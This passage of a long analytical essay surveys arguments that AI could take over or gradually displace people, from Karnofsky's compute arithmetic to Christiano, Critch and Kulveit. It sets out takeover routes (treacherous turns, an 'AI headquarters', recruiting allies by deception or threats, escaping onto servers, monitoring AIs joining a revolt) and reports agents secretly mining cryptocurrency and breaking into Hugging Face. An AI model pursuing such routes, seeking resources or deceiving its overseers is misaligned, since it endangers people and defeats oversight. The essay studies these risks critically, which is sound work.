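(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^(λ − β)

where λ measures how much extra research labour helps, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *c* is a constant. They assume that the amount of automated labour grows in proportion to *A*. Progress then accelerates if *r*, which is λ divided by β, is greater than 1. Using historical data from three areas of AI research, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9. On the averages of their figures, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. After each doubling of software quality, keeping up the old pace would take about 65% more labour, but the AIs supply 100% more. Each doubling therefore takes only 76% as long as the one before.

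If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and *d* would be about two weeks. If we extended the calculation indefinitely, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, almost the same date as in Bostrom's model. Chan and colleagues say physical limits make this impossible, so *r* must eventually fall below 1, but that leaves open how much progress happens first.

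It is also uncertain whether *r* is above 1 now. For two of the three research areas, the 90% interval around the estimate includes values below 1. The data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which may have made software progress look easier than it was. They also leave out most improvements developers make after a model's initial training, and including those would raise the estimate.

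Computing power is another difficulty, because AI researchers need it for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that whether software progress can explode depends largely on how well more thinking can replace some experiments. If it replaces them poorly, progress can explode only under conditions in which a fixed number of human researchers could also have made it explode. Chan and colleagues think the evidence on this is mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that the tasks only humans can do must also disappear quickly enough, or they will hold back everything else.

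Thorstad makes a similar point about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. This is a serious obstacle to infinite growth, but a tenfold speed-up is enough to bring *d* down to two weeks in Chan and colleagues' calculation. A more immediate problem is that training a leading model can take three months or more, so much of the progress would have to come from improving existing models.

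### Whether the argument needs a sudden step

Another objection is that the classic view overstates the danger by assuming a sudden step from an AI that can't escape to one that nobody can stop. If abilities grow gradually, people will first spend some time with AIs about as capable as themselves. They could study those AIs, use them to monitor stronger ones, and learn from failed attempts at deception. Misaligned AIs might also lose less by bargaining than by fighting.

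The treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to win, requires a sudden change in the AI's behavior but not in its capabilities. Even if progress is gradual, there will be a first AI that could win, and people will have tested their safety methods only on AIs that couldn't. The methods may still work, since aircraft that pass their tests usually fly safely afterwards, but a misaligned AI, unlike an aircraft, might know when it is being tested.

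Gradual progress can also be quick. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Davidson predicted that about three years would pass between AIs able to do a fifth of human work, by economic value, and AIs able to do all of it. Significantly superhuman AIs would follow within another year. Four years would give people much more time to react than an intelligence explosion lasting days or months, a point Thorstad makes about slower progress in general. But a patient AI would spend those years appearing harmless.

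## The case that many human-level AIs would be enough

The classic account depends on an AI being far more capable than the people who might oppose it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AIs no cleverer than people could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

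Karnofsky sets aside why AIs would attack and asks whether they would succeed. He supposes that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs with human-like abilities at research and planning, and that these AIs work together to overthrow us. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would be right to worry about those people even though none of them could touch anything on Earth, and he thinks we should worry about a large population of AIs for the same reason.

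Grace's doubts about a lone genius don't apply to a population of that size. Arithmetic can help determine whether that many AIs could exist.

### Karnofsky's calculation

It takes far more computing power to train an AI than to run it, much as it cost Microsoft far more to develop Windows than it costs anyone to use it. Whoever trains the first human-level AI will therefore have enough computing power to run a great many copies:

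copies that can run for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Compute here means a number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Karnofsky took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much compute it would take to train and run an AI that could transform the economy. He supposed that the first such AI arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. It takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the sum is

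10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^8

or about 320 million copies. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky assumes that running the AI takes about a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate, and that training it takes about ten times the compute the report expected anyone to have available in 2036. He chose these figures instead of the report's central ones to describe an AI that arrives fairly early, and says the central ones would give even more copies. A tenfold error in either figure would change the number of copies tenfold.

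Under this formula, the more computing power a human-level AI takes to train, the more copies its developer can run at the start, provided the computing power needed to run each copy stays the same. If someone finds a way to train a human-level AI with a thousandth of the compute, that developer begins with 320,000 copies instead of 320 million. Karnofsky's starting number is therefore least secure if human-level AI comes early and takes little compute to train.

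The year is a convention, and if the training took three months, the same chips could run about 1.3 billion copies at once for the next three months. But a developer that rented its chips and spent its whole budget on training would need the same amount of money again before it could run any copies for long. Karnofsky expects this to be easy because AIs that can do human-level work can earn money to pay for more hardware.

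### The same calculation with current figures

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though newer runs may be larger. The best starting point for the compute needed to run one copy is Epoch AI's late-2025 estimate of how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. Epoch AI estimated there that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token (a piece of text slightly shorter than a word). The calculation below uses 300 billion and assumes that Grok 4 needs about the same.

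We also have to decide how many tokens equal a second of human work, which Epoch AI estimated in two ways. The first is based on human thinking speed, about 380 words a minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 a second. The second is based on GPT-5, which used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 28 to 280 tokens for each second of human work.

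| Basis for one copy | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute for one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's inputs | 10^30 | 10^14 | 320 million |
| Human thinking speed (8.3 tokens a second) | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^12 | 6.3 million |
| Software tasks, low token use (28 a second) | 5 × 10^26 | 8.4 × 10^12 | 1.9 million |
| Software tasks, high token use (280 a second) | 5 × 10^26 | 8.4 × 10^13 | 190,000 |

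The table assumes that these copies work day and night, like Karnofsky's, and that chips perform as many operations per hour when running a model as when training one. In practice, they perform fewer when running one. If chips reached 40% of their theoretical speed in training and 15% in running (within the range Epoch AI assumes for running), the figures in the last three rows would fall by more than half.

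Even the highest of the three current figures is about a fiftieth of Karnofsky's. The difference comes entirely from training compute, which is 2,000 times smaller than he assumed, because running a copy takes the same amount of compute or less. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a training run would reach 10^30 FLOP around 2030, several years earlier than he supposed.

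But the formula leaves out the chips that companies already use to serve their customers. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 OpenAI alone could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day on such chips, enough to match the compute used to train Grok 4 every 50 days. That was enough for around 19 trillion tokens a day, which is the output of 80 million people if measured by human thinking speed, or 2.4 to 24 million if measured by software tasks. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, so we can't rule out that a single company was already close to Karnofsky's number.

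A more recent estimate, in Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), covers the whole world. Li and Bye used projected shipments of the fast memory that limits AI chip production to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the result is 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. Because agents don't sleep or take weekends off, they could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro.

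No single developer will own all of those chips. If one company had a tenth of them, it could run 3 to 17 million of the best agents. Delays in building data centres could also leave some chips idle for a while. But Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents is growing considerably faster than its raw computing power.

The larger caveat is that none of these AIs is fully human-level. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. An AI that did might be bigger or need more tokens per task, in which case the same chips could run fewer copies. But the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. So it seems plausible that the world's chips could run hundreds of millions of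 human-level AIs within a few years of the first one, but much less likely that its developer could run that many on the first day.

### From numbers to power

Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. The first developer runs copies of its AI to do research and make money, and other companies then use AIs throughout the economy, from management decisions to cars, robots and military drones. The AIs mostly behave themselves while they wait, as a discontented population does before a revolution. In his account, people see the things the AIs need being built, as the sceptic argued they would, but take this for economic growth.

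He concedes that most of the AIs' servers would be in a few places, which people could shut down if they realised what was happening. So the AIs would need some property of their own where nobody could switch them off, which he calls an "AI headquarters".

He thinks the AIs could get a headquarters with money and human help. AIs with the skills of scientists, engineers and traders could earn a good deal. They could recruit people by deceiving or threatening them, or by honestly promising to treat them better once AIs are in charge. These allies would own the property on paper, so it would look like any other business to the authorities. Or the AIs might stay on a company's servers and appear to work for it. Once the AIs had enough allies and capacity to do damage, governments might hesitate to attack their headquarters, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. The AIs would then keep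 growing until they could overpower everyone else.

Karnofsky calls this speculative and offers it only as an example. The weakest part is probably the claim that a "relatively modest amount of property" could house a huge population. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has computing power equal to about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. It cost about $35 billion and can draw about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The 7 million digital workers in the OpenAI estimate needed about 480,000 such chips, so New Carlisle could run about 10 million. At that efficiency, 300 million would need about thirty sites of the same size, which would cost about a trillion dollars and use too much power to hide from the electricity companies.

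A headquarters wouldn't have to house every AI. Ten thousand AIs would need about 700 chips, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building, and efficiency is improving quickly. But a group that size would be an organisation rather than a civilisation, so it would depend on the AIs still running on other people's servers, where people could turn them off.

Restricting the number of AIs might not remove the danger either. If people ran only a few human-level AIs while the world was full of suitable chips, anyone who obtained a lot of computing power could create a large population of them. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky consulted, calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped AI could copy itself onto a few servers, find some human allies and expand. Karnofsky thinks this is in many ways even more dangerous, because the escaped AI would have little competition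 for server space.

### A country of geniuses in a data centre

The best-known illustration of this idea comes from Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which asks readers to suppose that a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world around 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people. Amodei thinks a national security adviser should conclude that this country may be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune.

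Amodei's country has fewer AIs than Karnofsky's population, but they are cleverer and faster, so Amodei assumes more capability than Karnofsky's argument needs. Karnofsky stipulates that his AIs are hostile, while Amodei leaves open whether his are completely obedient, strange and alien in their motives, or something in between.

Speed can make up for small numbers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI progress, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. Together they would do as much thinking in a day as 50 million people. Speed also helps more than numbers on problems that must be solved in order, because extra thinkers can't start a step that depends on an unfinished one.

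Unlike a normal country, however, this one has no land, farms, ports or army. Other people own the building that houses it and supply its electricity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei expects such AIs to be able to build things autonomously, from words and videos to biological agents and weapons systems. They could finish a text inside the data centre, but to produce a weapon they would need materials, equipment and either robots or willing people. Fifty million geniuses would be good at finding these, and perhaps at persuading people to provide them, but thinking faster wouldn't make a delivery arrive or a cell culture grow any sooner.

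### Whether the copies would want the same thing

Both pictures treat a large number of AIs as one actor. Unlike human conspirators, copies of a single model begin with identical dispositions, but this doesn't guarantee a common aim. If every copy wants a high score on its own task, the copies want different things. They are natural allies only if their goal doesn't depend on which copy has it. For example, if every copy wants the world to contain as many chip factories as possible, it doesn't matter to them which one builds the factories.

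Copies also work for different employers, who give them different instructions and information. A copy at a bank and a copy at a hospital might share a goal but disagree about when to act on it. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that set up their own message board during a cybersecurity test show that AIs can cooperate without anyone asking them to. But they were all taking the same kind of test, so we can't infer that copies with conflicting jobs would also cooperate.

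### Whether more copies means more power

A million copies don't necessarily achieve a million times as much as one. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that even with millions of automated researchers, our ability to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results may limit progress. Copies of one model also share blind spots, which would add to the difficulty.

How much extra copies help depends on the work. If a million copies look for a profitable trading strategy, many of them will find the same few and compete the profit away, but if each tries to persuade a different person, they will hardly interfere with one another. Karnofsky's AIs would have to do both kinds of work. Their numbers would help a great deal in finding human allies, but probably much less in designing a new weapon, because most copies might be waiting for the result of the same experiment.

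The same difficulty affects their income. Karnofsky supposes that each AI might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, and that the AIs' combined online business might equal or exceed everything people produce. But programmers and traders are well paid partly because they are scarce, and 320 million more of them would drive their pay down. Li and Bye think there may be a glut of AI agents. They calculate that if a fifth of the computing power in their estimate earned money at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If all of it did, the total would be $13 to $27 trillion, in a world economy of more than $100 trillion. Prices would surely fall long before then. The money would also belong to the companies that own the AIs, unless the AIs could steal it or persuade someone to hand it over.

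### Whether the AIs could get the computing power

People already want most of the world's AI chips for other uses. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the capacity to run models of a fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand roughly tenfold, although the demand figure rests on imperfect proxies. If these estimates are right, chips will become harder to get and more expensive to rent.

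That would make things harder for an escaped AI, which would have to outbid paying customers or steal computing time that somebody would miss. It would matter much less to the AIs in Karnofsky's main scenario, because they would already be running on those chips. High demand means companies and governments want as many AIs as they can get. But these AIs couldn't spend all their time planning a takeover, since their employers would expect results. If a tenth of them could divert a tenth of their time unnoticed, only 1% of the population's labour would be available for a takeover. With 320 million copies, that would equal 3.2 million working on it full time, more than the number of people in most armies.

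### Karnofsky's answers on rivals and warnings

Karnofsky argues that having AIs spread across many companies and governments won't protect us if AIs as a group have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against us. The threat then depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. He is responding to the common objection that a balance of power will stop any of them from bringing down civilisation, which he finds a reasonable reply to many horror stories about new weapons.

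This follows from Karnofsky's premises, but it gives no reason to believe that AIs from rival developers would side with one another. People who trust in a balance of power deny that they would. The numbers are also less favourable to the AIs than he suggests. At the start, 320 million copies would face about 5 billion people of working age, who own all the land, factories and weapons. His argument relies on the AIs growing into the billions, and on people putting them in charge of much of that property in the meantime.

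A much smaller population of AIs might be enough if it were well organised, its opponents were divided and plenty of people were willing to work for it. Britain ruled hundreds of millions of Indians with a tiny number of its own people, because most of the soldiers and clerks who worked for it were Indian. If AIs could do the same, the size of their population would matter less than Karnofsky's calculation suggests, and his remarks about human allies would matter more.

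He discusses warning signs even more briefly, guessing that there would be some but doubting that people could use them to stop a takeover. Civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, and people still start fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. He also expected, correctly so far, that AIs would cause trouble in scattered incidents and that the world would keep using AI anyway.

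The analogy is weak because governments also put down many revolts, often after noticing the signs. A developer also has powers over its AIs that no government has over its citizens. It can read their messages, run a copy through a staged uprising to see what it does, and replace all of them with an earlier version overnight. But a developer with 100 million AIs would have to give most of the reading to other AIs, and in Karnofsky's scenario those AIs are part of the revolt.

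## The case that competing AIs could displace people gradually

In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs behave well until they can revolt together. Several other writers argue that people could lose control of the future without a revolt, because companies, governments and individuals would have good reasons to give AIs a little more control every year. The AIs wouldn't need a shared plan. They would compete with one another, much as companies do now, and people would gradually drop out of the competition.

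These writers disagree about whether AIs would have to be misaligned to displace people. If AIs with exactly the goals we intended could also do so, solving alignment wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

### Measurable goals and influence-seeking systems

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways people could lose control in *What failure looks like* (2019), one of which begins with trial and error. Suppose a city uses AI to run its police because it wants less crime. The city can't measure crime directly, but it can count reported crimes and complaints. An AI can try thousands of ways to lower those counts and keep the ones that work. Some of them prevent crimes, while others lower the counts just as well by discouraging victims from complaining or hiding police failures.

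Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Christiano worries that machine learning will make them much better at pursuing those goals but not the ones they can't measure. For a while people would notice when a measure was being gamed and choose a better one. But as the system became more complicated, they would have to let AIs choose the measures too, and would then need a way to measure how well the AIs did that. Meanwhile people would be getting richer, so they could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

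These AIs are misaligned in a fairly mild sense, because they pursue a stand-in for what people want but aren't plotting against anyone. This would plausibly weaken people's control, but it is less clear why the loss would be permanent. People would notice if their neighbours kept getting robbed, for example, even if crime statistics were misleading. For the loss to last, AIs would have to mislead people even about things they can see for themselves, or people would have to be unable to act on what they saw.

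Christiano's other route involves AIs that seek influence for its own sake. Training tries many behaviors and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system would score well, because doing a job well is a good way to get influence. If developers reward systems for seeming honest and helpful, they also reward influence-seekers that have learned to seem that way. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but thinks it very plausible that it would by default.

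These systems would make themselves useful for years. Occasionally one would fail badly (an automated company might make off with its money, for example), and people would repair the damage. Eventually society would depend on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if many of them failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures, in which influence-seeking systems would gain more by holding on to power than by continuing to obey. In a quieter version, military leaders issue an order and discover that their automated forces ignore it.

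This is similar to Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it happens in many systems at once. The systems must have misaligned goals, but they don't need to agree on a plan, because each responds to the same change in its situation, as depositors do in a bank run.

### Companies that run themselves

AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story about competition between companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that advises managers and soon does most of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities start trading mainly with one another, and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this a "production web", which can keep operating without input from companies outside it.

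The web of companies sells so many cheap goods that nobody can show in court that it harms consumers. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the companies still serve people or just keep them content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

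Critch retells the story with different details to show that they matter little. Software might replace engineers before managers, or managers before engineers. Regulators might demand better reports, but countries with looser rules would then attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries would either relax their rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, factories are spreading across the Earth in the second year. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If the person in front wanders off, somebody else leads and the group still arrives. Likewise, if people fix or shut down one AI company, competition will probably lead another to take its place.

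Nobody in this story plots anything, but it is less clear whether the AIs have the wrong goals. Critch says each company loosely aims to maximise production, and that its true objectives are opaque results of training. The shareholders need food and air, so they can't share those objectives. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could compete just as hard and still pay them dividends. It could also warn them and their government about where the competition was leading.

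A company's directors might tell its AI to stop consulting them, though, if competitors don't wait for their own boards to review decisions. They might do this even though every board would prefer that all boards kept their reviews. Over the years, the AI would then make many choices that the company's owners would have rejected. This seems possible, but a company that ends up destroying its owners' farmland is misaligned in the ordinary sense, however gradually it got there. So Critch's story does seem to require misaligned goals, although no developer has to make one dramatic mistake. It also requires governments to fail to regulate these companies, although they have strong reasons to do so and already regulate companies over much smaller harms.

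### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that people could permanently lose their influence even if each AI does what it was told to do. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. Voting and boycotts help too, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more. The dependence is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has needed people.

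For over a century, about 60% of America's GDP has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies sell coffee because people can pay for it, and people can pay for it mainly because other companies pay them to work. If AIs did that work better and more cheaply, most people would lose the income that gives companies a reason to serve them. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, people moved to others. That may not help if AIs are better at those too.

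Governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that treats its people badly enough loses revenue, and its police may refuse to obey. If it taxed AI companies and used automated police, it would have less reason to worry about either. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

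Cultures have depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AIs can now write, recommend and repeat ideas too. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AIs reproduce it easily.

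It may be hard to use one of these institutions to correct another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people who used to fund the government would then depend on it for money, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes. The companies would also have more and more money to lobby against the tax.

Competing AIs could gradually displace people even if none of them had misaligned goals or plotted a takeover. Each company or country gains by using more AI, while everyone shares the resulting loss of influence, much as everyone shares the harm from pollution. AIs that obeyed their users perfectly could make the problem worse, because they would make each user more competitive.

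But people can keep political power without being economically useful. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still is one. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. These examples are some evidence that a government wouldn't abandon its citizens as soon as it stopped needing their taxes. They are weaker evidence about a government with an automated army and civil service, because Norway still relies on Norwegians to enforce its laws and carry out its policies.

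### Selection for growth

Raymond Arnold's *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* optimistically assumes that AI progress is smooth, early superintelligences are fairly nice, defences stop any AI that tries to improve itself explosively, and there is an agreement to protect the Earth. Arnold still guesses that most biological humans would die, die out or have to give up much of their humanity within 10 to 80 years, and he considers 80 years very unrealistic.

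He expects this because of evolution. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify. If no authority controls all of them, some will be "grabby", meaning they take as many resources as they can. Grabby AIs will make more copies of themselves, and the copies will be grabby too. The nicer AIs can become a smaller share of the population without changing their minds.

Arnold illustrates the temptation with Factorio, a computer game in which the player builds factories on an alien planet. He tried not to harm the native creatures, but he needed oil, and the only fields he could find at first were in the middle of their colony. He eventually found oil elsewhere, but it took considerable time. Someone with fewer scruples or more competitors would have taken the fields in the colony.

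The argument assumes that some descendants of the first AIs end up with bad goals, but the first AIs can have fairly good ones, and no AI has to plot a takeover. Arnold says he is very uncertain about the argument. He also thinks superintelligent AIs might foresee the problem and agree to prevent it, but they would have to do so while the AIs that care about people were still dominant.

Selection works faster the more growth an AI gives up by leaving room for people. Suppose grabby AIs start with 1% of all AI resources and grow by 30% a year, while AIs that leave room for people grow by 28%. The grabby AIs would then need about 300 years to reach half. Leaving room for people might slow growth even less than that, since less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on the Earth. So slower growth alone probably wouldn't eliminate the nicer AIs within decades. A greater worry is that grabby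 AIs might take whatever the others had set aside for people, which they could do quickly if their rivals didn't stop them.

### Slow damage and sudden collapse

AI could also cause a slow catastrophe by making institutions fail. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or unrecoverable decline, such as a superintelligence turning everything into paperclips. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which no single emission does much harm.

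Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and hackers can get into people's refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news or their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Countries are too busy with their own crises to organise a recovery together.

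Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't require a misaligned AI to seek power, because people could do enough damage by misusing AI and depending on unreliable systems. Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may work better than ever but no longer serve people, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario institutions collapse. Such a collapse would be a poor way for AIs to take over, because it would also cut off their electricity.

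Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse could spread around the world, but it doesn't explain why the survivors couldn't rebuild, and the world economy did recover from Covid-19.

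### How a small share becomes a large one

A simple calculation shows how quickly gradual displacement could happen. Suppose AIs control 1% of the world's capital, meaning that they decide how to use it, whoever legally owns it. Their capital grows by 30% a year because they reinvest nearly everything, and the rest grows by 3%. If the total is 100 units at the start, the AIs' share after *t* years is

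1.30^*t* ÷ (1.30^*t* + 99 × 1.03^*t*)

| Year | AI-controlled capital | All other capital | AI-controlled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 10 | 14 | 133 | 9% |
| 20 | 190 | 179 | 52% |
| 30 | 2,620 | 240 | 92% |
| 40 | 36,100 | 323 | 99% |

The AIs reach half after about 20 years and 99% after about 40. Their starting share matters much less than the difference in growth rates. If they began with 0.01% instead of 1%, they would take about 40 years to reach half. If AI-controlled capital grew by 10% a year instead of 30%, they would take about 70.

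But the capital people control in this example has more than tripled. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose economic influence. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even their basic needs.

A small share isn't necessarily a loss of control either. Switzerland produces less than 1% of the world's output, but the Swiss still govern themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a more demanding test for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of getting it back. The calculation doesn't show either, so the argument needs another step.

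AIs and people could come to need the same land and energy. People now use roughly 20 terawatts of power. If energy use grew in proportion to total capital, it would be less than four times as high after 20 years, and solar panels covering about 1% of the world's land could supply it. After 40 years it would be about 364 times as high, and the panels would have to cover an area about as large as all the land on Earth, even if they averaged 50 watts per square metre over day and night.

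AIs would surely find ways to use less energy, or other places to get it. But at 30% annual growth, a tenfold improvement in efficiency delays the problem by only about nine years. Scarce land and energy might also slow growth long before then. The calculation suggests that AIs could control half of all capital without competing with people for much land, but that the competition could become severe within another 20 years.

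In Kulveit and colleagues' more extreme scenarios, AIs might outbid people for these resources. A family with three times as much capital would still be worse off if its food and rent cost ten times as much. People who owned land would benefit from higher prices as long as the law protected their property.

AIs could also displace people through political power. People's remaining capital is only useful to them if courts and police protect it. If AIs controlled 99% of the economy, they could have great influence over the courts, the police, or the politicians who write the laws. People might then lose what they had even if AIs never needed their land. Greater wealth does not always lead to such losses, however, since rich countries often trade peacefully with poorer ones.

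### Whether owners and voters could stop it

A natural objection is that people would still own the AIs. In the calculation, AI-controlled capital grows by 30% a year only because its owners let AIs reinvest the profits. If the owners took enough in dividends to reduce its growth to 3%, its share would stay at 1%. A government could do the same with an annual tax of about 21% on AI-controlled capital.

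*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers the objection that "A-corps", corporations that AIs run and people own, would speed up gradual disempowerment. It replies that the profits from automating human work will have to go somewhere. An owner has little reason to let an AI spend the company's money on private goals that the owner doesn't share. For other kinds of disempowerment, the paper suggests a political remedy.

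Ownership helps only if the owners know what is going on. Christiano imagines investors who own very profitable companies and try to use their wealth to change the world. The investors lose nothing on paper, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

Kulveit and colleagues also mention the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution, despite starting from a strong position. Those entrepreneurs owned the new factories, so the comparison suggests that people who own shares in AI companies might do well while those who depend on wages or older kinds of property lose influence. Most people own few shares, so they would have to rely on their votes.

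In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment greatly underestimate what people would do about it. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing only the feedback that makes things worse. He thinks people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back. He expects this to begin before very advanced AI arrives, because people will react to the prospect of it. He calls this upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks that some of the most serious disruption could come from it, as well as from the technology itself.

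Jedlička is right that displacement is unlikely to be as smooth as the numbers in the table, but the writers he criticises do give resistance some attention. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice displacement and coordinate to stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Christiano expects large but mostly misdirected populist movements. None of these writers shows whether resistance would succeed or fail. A serious conflict over AI could also reduce people's control.

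People would have the most power to stop displacement early on, when strikes could work because employers still needed workers, and officials still carried out election results. At that stage, AIs would control a few per cent of capital and most of the effects would be pleasant. In the example, AI-controlled capital is still below 10% after ten years.

Competition between countries makes it harder for any one of them to act alone. If one country introduced the 21% tax, companies could move their AIs to a country without it. The first country would keep more control over its own economy, but that economy would become a smaller part of the world's. It could avoid this if the countries with most of the chips and factories agreed on the same tax.

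### What agents do with money and computing power now

Most AI agents that handle money today spend someone else's money. An agent that orders groceries uses its owner's account, and the owner keeps the groceries and can cancel the card. Similarly, if an agent ran a business, the profits would go to the business's owner. Agents probably can't yet run most companies without help, since leading models still fell short when Epoch AI tried them on its own staff's work.

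*Rogue AI is already here*, a Fortune opinion piece by David Krueger (2026), one of Kulveit's co-authors, describes the incident that looks most like an AI gathering resources for itself. According to a report from March, an AI agent in China had secretly used some of its host system's computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a digital currency's network in exchange for new coins. Krueger says nobody knows why the agent did this. He adds that AI developers, unlike the operators of critical infrastructure, have no duty to report such incidents or let outsiders investigate.

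If the report is accurate, the agent took something useful that nobody had given it and tried to make money with it. This is what we would expect from an AI that wanted resources, but it could also be an odd habit picked up in training. Krueger doesn't report that the agent kept any coins, spent them or tried to run anywhere else. It used computers that other people owned and could turn off. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also gained access to computers, and access is easier to take away than property.

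To accumulate resources over the long term, an agent would have to earn more than its computing power costs, keep the money where its operator couldn't reach it, invest it to earn more, and continue doing so after people found out. The mining agent may have started on the first of these steps.

An agent would also need a long time to acquire even 1% of the world's household wealth, which totals something like $500 trillion. If it started with $10,000 and made 30% a year, it would take about 76 years to reach that 1%, or $5 trillion. Even if it doubled its money every year, it would take about 29 years.

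People could put AIs in control of that much capital far sooner by letting them manage investments and companies. The 1% in the example is therefore much more likely to come from ordinary business decisions than from theft or mining. A large pension fund that let an AI choose all its investments would put hundreds of billions of dollars under AI control at once, even though the fund's members would still own every share.

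## The case that a slow transition can stay peaceful or be corrected

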